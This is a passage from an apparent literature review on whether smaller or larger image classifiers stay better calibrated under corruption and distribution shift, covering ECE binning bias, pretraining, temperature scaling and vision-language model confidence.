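Ghanathe and Wilton interpret such differences in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that comes from limited data or knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty, which they treat as irreducible, comes from randomness in the data or from the limitations of the model. They class blur and digital corruptions as mainly epistemic, noise as mainly aleatoric, and weather as a mixture.

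The fog and noise results could be explained if small networks responded more to epistemic uncertainty and large networks more to aleatoric uncertainty. Fog would then lower confidence more in the small networks, and noise would lower it more in the large ones. I think two columns of figures are too little evidence for this explanation, and the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is itself problematic.

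Fog is a poor test case because it belongs to both categories. Blur or pixelation, which Ghanathe and Wilton class as mainly epistemic, would test the idea more directly. If the fall in confidence shrank with each stack under those corruptions, as it does under fog, the account would have much stronger support.

The definition also classes uncertainty from "model limitations" as irreducible. But adding a stack to a one-stack network may remove a limitation. An experiment that varies model size changes this uncertainty, so it is odd to treat it as fixed.

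Noise is also a doubtful example of irreducible uncertainty. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 broad categories, where chance accuracy is 6.25%. Networks trained on all the distortions in the set except uniform noise, or all except salt-and-pepper noise, reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise they had not seen. Networks trained on that noise reached more than 70%, and those trained on uniform noise outperformed human observers on it. Some noise does permanently destroy information, but most of the error in this experiment disappeared with the right training data, which makes it epistemic by Ghanathe and Wilton's own definition.

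The improvement was also specific to the type of noise used in training. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. The architecture was the same throughout, so training data can greatly change a network's response to noise without any change in its size.

Finally, the softmax output of a single network cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A confidence of 0.6 could mean that the image is ambiguous or that it is unlike the training data. An ensemble can roughly separate the two. Researchers commonly use the mean entropy of its members to measure aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Training five copies of each of the four ResNets and plotting their disagreement under fog, blur and noise would test the explanation.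 It would also provide the missing data on how much results vary between training runs.

### Very small networks since 2025

The peer-reviewed version of the method appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. In its abstract, Ghanathe and Wilton emphasise lower memory use, faster prediction and better detection of drops in accuracy, and do not mention the size comparison. The omission seems reasonable, because the comparison motivated the design, and the design can succeed even if smaller networks are less overconfident only on some corruptions.

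*SNAP-UQ* (2025), a later paper on microcontroller networks, describes signals derived from the softmax, including the outputs of early exits, as brittle under corruption. It proposes estimating uncertainty without softmax confidence, by adding small heads that predict a layer's activations from those of the layer before it. The further the real activations are from the prediction, the higher the estimated uncertainty. The heads use 8-bit integers and a small look-up table so that the method fits on the chip.

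*TCUQ* (2025) estimates uncertainty from how consistently the network behaves over a short stretch of the device's continuous input stream. It then adjusts the threshold for rejecting a prediction as the stream continues.

These designs are indirect evidence at most. Researchers may look for a better signal even if small networks are somewhat less overconfident than large ones, and those proposing an alternative to the softmax have an incentive to stress its faults. Still, the designs count against concluding from the size result that a small network's confidence can be trusted. *SNAP-UQ* adds that well-known OOD detectors work well on larger networks but less reliably on very compact ones. Results seem to transfer poorly between small and large networks, and a comparison of ResNets with one to four stacks may be weak evidence about networks a thousand times larger.

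### Depth and parameter count

Adding a stack makes a ResNet deeper, and in the usual design each new stack also has twice as many filters as the one before. The standard three-stack version has 78,600 parameters, nearly three quarters of them in the third stack. A fourth stack with twice as many filters as the third would bring the total to about 300,000. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the jump at the fourth stack comes from the extra layers, the extra parameters or both.

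An older study of much larger networks separates them to some extent. Geirhos and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet with twelve kinds of distortion, and in a supplement they plot the mean predictive entropy over the 1,000 classes. Parameter counts here are approximate:

| Network | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 7 million |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 144 million |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 60 million |

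Entropy generally rose as the distortion got stronger. But under uniform noise, and under "eidolon" distortions that scramble the structure of a picture, all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher levels. ResNet-152 also became more certain under stronger blur. It was consistently more confident than the other two networks.

The strongest blur in that experiment had a standard deviation of 40 pixels, on pictures 224 pixels wide. That much blur leaves little of any object visible, so a network whose confidence rises under it is not responding to the loss of evidence. With strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as "bottle". The distortion may resemble a pattern the network has learned to detect, as Kang and colleagues suspected of their age-estimating network.

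The comparison between ResNet-152 and VGG-19 supports the view that smaller networks are less overconfident only if "smaller" means shallower. VGG-19 is shallower and was less confident, but it has more than twice as many parameters. Most of them, around 124 million, are in three fully connected layers at the end, which add very little depth. Counting parameters gives these layers' parameters the same weight as those in the convolutional layers that extract features, which is one reason to doubt that the total is the right measure of size here.

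Depth does not reliably predict which networks are more confident either. The 2026 comparison *Beyond Accuracy* found higher entropy, and so less certainty, in GoogLeNet than in a network based on VGG16. GoogLeNet is the deeper of the two but has fewer parameters.

ResNet-152's confidence has other possible explanations. Geirhos and colleagues took their test pictures from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably trained on the undistorted originals. A network that fits its training set more closely would make more confident predictions on those originals, and perhaps on mildly distorted versions. A network that recognises a dog but not its breed will also have high entropy over the 1,000 classes, even though its answer counts as correct among the experiment's 16 broad categories. The three networks differ in design and training as well as size.

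An experiment that isolated the effect of depth would make a network deeper while narrowing its layers to keep the number of parameters constant. Among older work, the controlled comparisons by Guo and colleagues come closest to this, but each increase in depth or width also added parameters, and the comparisons used only clean images.

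## The case that larger networks stay better calibrated under shift

In 2021 Minderer and colleagues measured calibration on clean and shifted images, using much larger networks than Guo and colleagues had tested. On strongly corrupted images, larger networks had smaller calibration error than smaller ones for most of the architectures they examined. On clean images, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated, which fits the earlier comparisons of depth and width by Guo and colleagues, where larger, more accurate networks seemed worse calibrated. If the result on corrupted images holds generally, an engineer who picks a small network for a camera used in fog gets lower accuracy and less trustworthy probabilities.

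### How the study compared sizes

Minderer and colleagues measured 180 networks from 16 families on 79 test sets. A family is one design, trained in one way and published at several sizes, so a comparison within a family holds far more constant than a comparison of ResNet-152 with VGG-19. Six of the families in the main analysis cover a range of sizes:

| Family | Design and pretraining | Parameters (millions) |
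|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | convolutional, partly unlabelled images | 7.9 to 66.7 |
| BiT | ResNet, large labelled datasets | 25.5 to 936.5 |
| SimCLR | ResNet, unlabelled images | 25.6 to 383.8 |
| MLP-Mixer | fully connected layers, large labelled datasets | 59.9 to 589.7 |
| ViT | transformer, large labelled datasets | 86.9 to 633.2 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | convolutional, hashtags from social media | 88 to 829 |

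The test sets are the ImageNet validation images, the 75 corrupted sets of ImageNet-C and three sets with natural shifts. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that were hard for a ResNet-50 to classify. The smallest BiT network is a ResNet-50, so this selection may have made ImageNet-A harder for it than for the larger BiT networks, which complicates comparing sizes on that set.

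To compute the ECE, Minderer and colleagues sorted the predictions by confidence and divided them into 100 equal-mass bins, each holding 400 of the 40,000 test predictions. They computed the ECE before and after temperature scaling, and fitted each temperature on the other 10,000 clean validation images. They left the corrupted copies of those 10,000 images out of the test.

ECE needs to be measured both before and after temperature scaling because a network's average confidence can hide the trend. The EfficientNet family was underconfident on clean images, probably because it was the only family trained with label smoothing. Corruption usually makes networks overconfident, which at first offset the underconfidence, so the family's ECE fell as the images got worse. After temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, its ECE rose with corruption severity, as it did for the other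 families.

### Clean images, then corrupted ones

On clean images, larger networks are slightly but fairly consistently worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks, R50x1 with 25.5 million parameters and R101x3 with 388 million. With pretraining on ImageNet, the smaller one had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling and the larger one 0.0272. The larger network's ECE was also higher by 0.013 with pretraining on ImageNet-21k and by 0.005 with pretraining on JFT-300, a collection of 300 million images. In the ViT family, a larger network with an error rate of 11.8% had an ECE of 0.017, against 0.010 for a smaller one with an error rate of 19.4%. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, since its larger networks were both more accurate and better calibrated.

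These are small penalties next to the gains in accuracy, which Minderer and colleagues judge to be worth more in most practical uses.

As ImageNet-C corruptions grew more severe, classification error and calibration error generally rose together, and both tended to rise more slowly in larger networks. At high severity, the order within most families had reversed, so that larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones. The reversal was visible in the raw probabilities and clearer after temperature scaling. However, the evidence consists of plotted trend lines, with no estimate of how much a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce ECE.

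Calibration under shift also varied by model family, worsening more slowly in MLP-Mixer and ViT, the two without convolutions, than in the others. At any given accuracy on clean images, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, and changing BiT's size did not close the gap. Minderer and colleagues conclude that size cannot fully explain the differences between families, and they suspect that architecture is a major cause. The networks with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on clean images also had the best combinations on the natural shifts.

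### Confidence that accuracy justifies

The likeliest reason for the reversal is that larger networks make fewer additional errors when an image deteriorates. Overconfidence on corrupted images depends on two falls and a starting point:

overconfidence (corrupted) = overconfidence (clean) + fall in accuracy − fall in confidence

Confidence normally falls by less than accuracy, so each lost point of accuracy adds to the overconfidence. In the invented example below, both networks lose half a point of confidence for every point of accuracy they lose.

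| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted confidence | Overconfidence, clean | Overconfidence, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Large | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The small network's confidence falls by 0.18 and the large one's by only 0.07. The small network is still more overconfident, because the large one stayed confident about images it could still classify correctly. The example also reproduces both of the 2021 findings. The large network's calibration starts 0.01 worse, and the order flips once the small network has lost only two more points of accuracy than the large one.

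Differences in accuracy may therefore explain some of the apparent conflict with Ghanathe and Wilton, whose fog figures record only the fall in confidence.

A weak response to corruption helps only if the answers stay correct. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe networks that respond weakly but give wrong answers. They froze 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained one linear layer on top of each. Some encoders had learned from satellite and aerial images and others from ImageNet. The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption, averaging about 0.82 on an index that equals 1 when the arrangement of the features is unchanged, compared with about 0.61 for the ImageNet encoders. But the satellite encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task. About 14% of their predictions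 were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and involved a large change in features, compared with 6% for the ImageNet encoders. These are correlations from a single training run.

The same study provides further evidence that calibration worsens as accuracy falls. Simulated cloud cut the average accuracy of the 16 encoders from 0.84 to 0.34 at severity 3 and to 0.15 at severity 5. At severity 5, their ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Motion blur was milder. At severity 3, average accuracy was 0.66, and 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2.

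Minderer and colleagues found a strong correlation between calibration error and classification error in every family. For some families, a power law fitted well, ECE = a·xᵏ, where x is the classification error. They note that some correlation is expected because random noise in a network's scores would raise both errors. This relationship can't fully explain the effect of size. If it did, the more accurate networks in a family would also have lower ECE on clean images, and in most families they don't. Something else, possibly longer growth of the logits, makes large networks slightly worse calibrated on clean images, but under heavy corruption the effect of their higher accuracy outweighs it.

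### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

Minderer and colleagues found in their own data that comparisons of this kind can mislead, because the ECE of a finite test set is a biased estimate and the size of the bias depends on the network's accuracy.

Wide bins can bias the ECE downward, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. The more troublesome bias is upward, because the ECE takes absolute values and so counts chance deviations as error. For example, if a perfectly calibrated network makes 400 predictions with a confidence of 0.5, 200 of them will be right on average, but the actual count will usually be higher or lower. The average deviation is about 8 predictions, which adds an apparent error of 0.02 in that bin.

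Minderer and colleagues derive the upward bias exactly for a version of ECE that squares the gap in each bin:

expected estimate = true value + (1/n) Σ_i Var(C − A | bin i)

Here n is the number of test images, C is the confidence of a prediction, and A is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance within a bin is

Var(C − A) = α(1 − α)(1 − 2δ) + Var(C)

where α is the bin's accuracy and δ is how much more confident the network is, on average, when right than when wrong. (The published statement of the result has 1 − δ, but the derivation gives 1 − 2δ.) The product α(1 − α) is largest when α is 0.5, so a network that is right more than half the time reduces its own bias by becoming more accurate. A better separation between right and wrong answers, which raises δ, reduces it further.

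The sum has one term per bin, so the bias grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins, and it grows faster for the less accurate network. Take a small network with a true calibration error of 0.010 and a large one with 0.015. Let the average variance within a bin be 0.12 for the small network and 0.06 for the large one, and use 40,000 test images. All of these numbers are invented except the last. The square root of the expected estimate is then:

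| Number of bins | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.040 | 0.031 |

With 15 bins, ECE correctly ranks the small network as better calibrated, but with 100 or 500 bins it doesn't. Minderer and colleagues saw this with real BiT networks on clean ImageNet images. After temperature scaling, ECE was almost linearly related to classification error, and the number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down.

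Any study that compares networks of different sizes runs this risk, because size nearly always changes accuracy. The bias is least harmful to the finding on clean images, because it inflates the ECE of the less accurate network, usually the smaller one, and the larger networks still came out worse calibrated. It matters more for the finding on corrupted images, where it makes the larger network look better by comparison as long as both networks are right more than half the time. But with 400 predictions per bin, the bias can add no more than about 0.02, and it adds much less when a bin's true gap between confidence and accuracy is large, as it tends to be under heavy corruption. The bias can be larger on the smaller natural test sets. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, or 75 per bin, so the bias there could reach 0.046.

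Minderer and colleagues repeated their main plots with different numbers of bins and binning methods, and the relations between networks largely held. They also used the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so the team subtracted the score predicted from each network's error rate and compared the remainders. This allows a fair comparison of families at equal accuracy, but it also removes any benefit of size that comes through accuracy, so it can't test the explanation given above.

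A comparison of network sizes should use the same number of test images and bins for every network, and the ranking should hold when the number of bins changes. Plotting ECE against error also helps, because a network that is better on both rarely loses its rank when the bins change. Replacing the true outcomes with random ones drawn from the network's own confidences gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network would have scored, and a difference between two sizes that is smaller than this is weak evidence. By this standard, the jump in ECE at Ghanathe and Wilton's fourth stack is large enough to trust, but the clean ECEs of their three smaller networks are so close that their order might well change with different bins.

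### What counted as large

The smallest network in the 2021 comparison has 7.9 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as the three-stack ResNet that Ghanathe and Wilton built for microcontrollers. The two studies have no sizes in common. Both could be right if confidence under corruption rises as a very small network grows and calibration improves again among very large ones. Clarté and colleagues found such a peak in their two-layer model. Their model would also predict that larger networks past the peak are better calibrated on clean data, but most families showed the opposite.

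A second difference is that nearly all of these networks were pretrained on very large image collections before fine-tuning on ImageNet, while the microcontroller networks were trained only on CIFAR-10. With little training data, networks may not become more robust as they grow, and the argument from accuracy depends on larger networks being more robust.

Minderer and colleagues also use "larger" loosely. They order the models in a family by approximate pretraining computation, because parameter counts can be misleading. For example, one ViT has slightly fewer parameters than another but cuts images into smaller patches, needs more computation and is more accurate. The two largest MLP-Mixers both have 589.7 million parameters, but the one ranked higher was trained on 2.5 billion images instead of 300 million. Part of the apparent effect of size in that family's plots is therefore due to data.

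### Results since 2021

Later studies seldom repeat the comparison directly, and those that come closest do not agree with it.

The closest to a direct test is an appendix by Roschewitz and colleagues, which plots ECE on natural shifts against model size for networks trained from scratch. Calibration tended to worsen with size, the reverse of the 2021 result. The six networks range from MobileNet, with a few million parameters, to ViT-Base, with about 87 million, and only two of them, both ResNets, share an architecture. Transformers usually need a lot of data, and some of the training sets were small (one had 37,570 images), so ViT-Base may have done badly for reasons other than its size. The appendix gives no numerical estimate of the trend. Still, the result fits the idea that the benefit of size depends on pretraining, and it covers hospital scanners and wildlife cameras, which ImageNet-C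 leaves out.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey, measured 326 networks on ImageNet and found no statistically significant rank correlation between the number of parameters and calibration error. It measured calibration only on clean images. Pooling model families can also hide the kind of trend Minderer and colleagues describe, because a small rise within each family can disappear among the larger differences between families. The paper is inconsistent about accuracy, reporting a negative correlation with calibration error in one passage but leaving accuracy off the list of significant correlates in another.

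In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) say their results contradict those of 2021. They compared generations of networks, without varying size within each design. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right on 86.2% of clean ImageNet images and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. But ConvNeXt's error was underconfidence, and temperature scaling lowered the two ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, which made the more accurate network slightly better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues had warned that average confidence can mask differences like this. The study's results on four biomedical datasets are a more serious challenge, because convolutional networks of both generations were better calibrated than transformers on them.

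The preference for transformers has some independent support on ImageNet. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) changed the brightness of 1,000 images by up to 50% in either direction and used a calibration measure that needs no bins. A ViT had a lower error than a ResNet at every brightness. A second measure in the same experiment ranked different networks best at different brightness levels, so the result still depends on the choice of measure even without bins. Minderer and colleagues found good calibration in CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, but the design alone does not ensure it. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), CLIP's calibration depends on the training data, and CLIP networks trained on a different collection were clearly worse calibrated than standard ones.

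The satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues casts doubt on whether good calibration on clean images carries over to shifted ones. They ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under cloud, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. At severity 3, τ was 0.07. Ranking the encoders by clean accuracy predicted the shifted ECE somewhat better, with a τ of 0.27, but with only 16 encoders both figures are imprecise. No encoder was the best calibrated under every corruption. At severity 3, Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, was the best calibrated under cloud, with an ECE of 0.09. Its ECE was also 0.09 under motion blur, where ViT-L/16, roughly ten times its size, had 0.04.

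## The case that pretraining and training method matter more than size

Pretraining, which the microcontroller networks lacked, may explain some of the advantage that larger networks had in the 2021 study. Roschewitz and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and size by training some classifiers from random weights and others from foundation models, which had already learned general visual features from large datasets. The classifiers that started from foundation models were better calibrated, and the researchers attribute this to pretraining rather than size. If they are right, an engineer choosing a network for a foggy site should consider how it was trained before how many parameters it has.

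### Random and pretrained starting weights

Of the study's 420 networks, 240 were trained from scratch, using six architectures and five loss functions on eight tasks. The other 180 start from pretrained encoders, with four general encoders used on every task and a biomedical one used on the four medical tasks. These totals equal the number of possible combinations, so each combination probably ran only once. If so, the study can't show how much a result changes when the same network is retrained.

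In one task, networks learn to grade diabetic eye disease from 35,126 images in one collection and are then tested on two others. The collections come from different countries, and the equipment ranges from high-quality scanners to phone cameras.

The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated on both clean and shifted data, whichever recalibration method was used. The advantage was clearer in the Brier score than in the ECE, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the fine-tuned networks were more accurate. Pretraining may therefore help in the way size seemed to help in 2021, by preventing extra errors on shifted images. Comparing networks with and without pretraining at equal accuracy on the shifted data would test this.

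Another concern is that pretrained encoders may have already been trained on the test subclasses in two of the eight tasks, Living17 and Entity30. Both tasks use ImageNet pictures and create the shift by testing on subclasses, such as breeds, that were absent from the classifier's training data. But pretraining collections often contain ImageNet or very similar pictures. This is less of a concern for mammograms and tissue slides.

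In the appendix, calibration worsened with size among networks trained from scratch. But ViT-Base, the largest of them, was better calibrated when it started from the weights of DINOv2, a foundation model with the same architecture. This is the most direct evidence against size as the explanation, because calibration improved without any change in the number of parameters.

That comparison holds size fixed and varies the pretraining. The study does not include the reverse comparison, which would fine-tune several sizes of one pretrained encoder. Minderer and colleagues ran that comparison and found that calibration under shift improves with size, so extra parameters may help only after pretraining.

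### Losses that lower confidence everywhere

Changing the loss function gives a cleaner test because it doesn't change the network's size. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which subtracts a small multiple of the predictive entropy from the loss and so favours less certain predictions. On the shifted versions of Living17 and Entity30, networks trained this way had half the ECE of networks trained with plain cross-entropy. This combination gave the lowest ECE of the five losses on seven of the eight tasks. Accuracy was also similar for every loss, so the lower ECE must have come from the change in confidence.

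A two-class calculation suggests why neither method alone did as well as the two combined. At the strengths used in the study, the loss on a training image is lowest at a confidence of 0.99995 with entropy regularisation, 0.975 with label smoothing and 0.964 with both. Entropy regularisation at this strength therefore hardly restrains a network that has fitted its training set. But label smoothing alone gives nearly the same value as both methods together, so the calculation is at best part of the explanation.

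The advantage applied to the raw probabilities, but after recalibration no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on clean images, which would happen if the combined loss lowered confidence on all images, clean or shifted.

### Underconfidence that shift cancels

Hekler and colleagues found something similar in publicly available networks. They compared three older designs (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin) with three recent ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On clean ImageNet images, the recent networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE of 0.094 implies an average confidence of about 0.77.

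On the 95 corrupted sets of ImageNet-C, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the older networks rose with corruption severity, while that of the recent ones fell. On ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs, the recent networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original pictures, and the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

Size doesn't explain the split, because ConvNeXt and ViT each have slightly under 90 million parameters, and the version of EVA in the study has about 22 million, fewer than ResNet-50. Pretraining on a larger dataset can't fully explain it either, because the ViT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, and say that separating them would take a large training effort.

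Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for the same reason as in the underconfident EfficientNet family of 2021. Shift generally raised the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) in all six networks. This makes a positive gap larger but first moves a negative gap towards zero, which lowers ECE.

A network whose confidence never changed could also show a falling ECE. Suppose it gives every picture a confidence of 0.77, and mild fog lowers its accuracy from 0.86 to 0.77. Its ECE falls from 0.09 to zero, but its entropy histograms for clean and fogged pictures are identical, so no threshold could separate the two. A falling ECE is therefore no evidence that a network's confidence responded to the corruption.

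ConvNeXt's confidence did fall under severe shifts. Its accuracy dropped a long way, yet its average confidence stayed below its accuracy. Since confidence began at most 0.094 below accuracy, it must have fallen by at least the drop in accuracy minus 0.094. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the other recent networks, some of which ended slightly overconfident.

### Temperature scaling under severe shift

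Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence by raising confidence on every picture. This worked well for ConvNeXt on clean data, but on corrupted pictures it can undo the benefit of starting out underconfident. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The three more elaborate methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also left EVA worse calibrated than no correction.

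The invented example below has ten classes. Within each row, every picture has the same confidence, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes. A temperature of 0.85 calibrates the network on clean pictures.

| Condition | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Raw gap | Confidence at T = 0.85 | Gap at T = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
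| Medium severity | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.76 | +0.06 |
| High severity | 0.45 | 0.47 | +0.02 | 0.56 | +0.11 |

The gap rises by 0.11 from clean images to high-severity corruption, with or without the correction. The uncorrected network's gap ends close to zero only because it started at −0.09.

In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) trace the problem to the share of errors in the set used to fit the temperature. Each misclassified picture adds a large amount to the loss and pushes the fitted temperature up, while correctly classified ones mostly push it down. For example, if a two-class network leads by 2 logits when it is right and by 1 when it is wrong, the temperature that minimises the loss is about 0.66 with 10% errors and about 1.57 with 40%. The clean pictures need sharper probabilities and the corrupted ones need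 flatter probabilities, so no single temperature suits both.

Their remedy fits a second temperature on a deliberately hard set, with ten misclassified pictures for every correct one, and blends it with the ordinary temperature. The weight on the ordinary temperature is the network's average confidence on the new data divided by its average confidence on clean data. This generally improved calibration under shift in their tests without harming it on clean data. But the method can adjust for shift only when average confidence falls. If a digit classifier's average confidence stayed at 0.99 on foggy images, the weight would remain close to 1 and the correction would hardly change.

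A simpler remedy is to add texture photographs to the calibration set, as Roschewitz and colleagues did. Adding about one for every ten ordinary pictures gave a good balance between calibration on clean inputs and on shifted ones. The method also helped networks fine-tuned from foundation models, giving them the best balance on six of the eight tasks.

With ensembles of three networks, the same textures often made calibration worse. Ensembles did better under shift when each member was given its own ordinary temperature before averaging, although a single temperature fitted after averaging worked better on clean pictures. The signed gap may explain this too. Averaging well-calibrated members lowers confidence where they disagree, which can leave the ensemble underconfident on clean data. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this underconfidence, so it is no longer there as a margin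 when the inputs shift.

Comparisons between sizes have the same problem. Suppose a small network has a gap of zero on clean pictures and corruption adds 0.08, while a large one starts at −0.09 and corruption adds 0.11. On corrupted pictures the large network looks much better, with a gap of 0.02 against 0.08. If recalibration removes both starting gaps and leaves the changes as they were, the small network does better, with a gap of 0.08 against 0.11. The raw result is useful to someone who intends to deploy the large network without recalibrating it, but it isn't evidence that size helps, because the same training recipe might have made the small network underconfident too.

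Comparing the signed gap before and after recalibration would reveal such cases. The 2021 advantage for larger networks passes this check fairly well, since it became clearer after temperature scaling. However, a network like EVA may look worse in recalibrated results than it would in use with its raw probabilities.

### Medical and satellite pictures

The behaviour Hekler and colleagues saw on ImageNet did not persist after fine-tuning on medical images. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT models on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets, regardless of generation. When the team corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, calibration error rose along with classification error for every architecture, including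 ConvNeXt and BEiT.

The designs of ConvNeXt and BEiT were the same as before, so Hekler and colleagues infer that ECE on ImageNet fell because of training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar pictures. But pretraining on everyday photographs evidently did not lower ECE in the same way on images of skin lesions, and architecture still made a consistent difference among these pretrained networks.

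The results on the smallest dataset, a collection of 780 ultrasound pictures, deserve some caution. Even if all the pictures were used for testing, the study's 15 bins would hold an average of only 52 each. A perfectly calibrated bin of that size with a confidence of 0.8 would show an error of about 0.04 by chance. This bias also favours accurate networks, which here were the convolutional ones, but it seems unlikely to explain why the ranking was the same on all four datasets.

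These results can be reconciled with those of Roschewitz and colleagues, whose pretrained encoders were mostly transformers and did well on medical tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, while Hekler and colleagues compared pretrained networks with one another. Pretraining could help transformers a great deal and still leave them behind pretrained convolutional networks.

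Pretraining on closely related images can also fail to help. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues, every encoder received the same ordinary colour images for two of the datasets. On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images had an average ECE of 0.023, and those pretrained on ImageNet had 0.024. Under simulated cloud at severity 3, the averages were 0.44 and 0.25. Satellite and aerial pretraining seems to have led to much worse calibration under cloud than ImageNet pretraining, although the two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size.

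Temperature scaling and deep ensembles could not offset the damage. Replacing the usual last layer with a Gaussian process, a classifier that accounts for uncertainty in its own fit, worked better. It roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Greater accuracy under shift does not guarantee better calibration in other image tasks either. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The newer networks, both transformers and convolutional networks, kept far more of their accuracy under shift than older ResNet-based ones, but calibration error rose sharply for all of them.

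### Models that answer in words

Researchers can measure the confidence of a language model, or of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, by the probability of the words in its answer or by prompting it to state its confidence as a number. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested both measures on 100 photographs of food with six kinds of damage, including blur, glare and low light, at three severities. He compared Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and stored the smaller model's weights at two levels of numerical precision. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

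| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, word probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 16-bit | 0.904 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2 billion, 4-bit | 0.888 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | 0.935 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

At 4-bit precision, the larger model's word probabilities were a much better guide than the smaller model's. This favours size, but storing the smaller model's weights at 16 bits produced most of the same gain. The study has no 16-bit version of the larger model, so it is unclear whether size would matter as much at full precision. The results also rest on few errors, since an accuracy of 0.935 over 1,900 predictions leaves about 124 mistakes, or six or seven for each combination of damage and severity.

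Two other studies found that larger models' confidence was not consistently more reliable. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested language models on increasingly specialised questions. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as smaller models' did. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller and larger vision-language models of the same family on questions about medical images. The larger model was better calibrated in eight of the 15 comparisons and worse in seven. Going from 2 billion to 7 or 8 billion parameters made almost no difference on average, and going to 30 billion or more made calibration slightly worse.

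Where calibration improves with size, accuracy may again be the reason. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task. The larger models had lower ECE because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to this nearly fixed confidence.

The same study found that the right temperature depends heavily on the questions. For one model with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. If the temperature divides the log-odds, a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes about 0.91 on ARC and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Even with the right temperature, rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original confidence contains no information about which is which,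 as *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) notes.

Training method has a clearer effect in these models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, harms calibration. The tuned models were up to 26% more confident in their own answer than in the identical answer presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is reduced the overconfidence without retraining. These tests did not involve shifted inputs.

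*CALIBER* (2026) tested a training method under shift on models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. After calibration training on mathematics problems, both models had lower ECE than the strongest comparable baseline on general trivia and on graduate-level science questions. The researchers separately interpret their results on SimpleQA, a more extreme shift.

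## Early exits and pruned networks as tests of the effect of size

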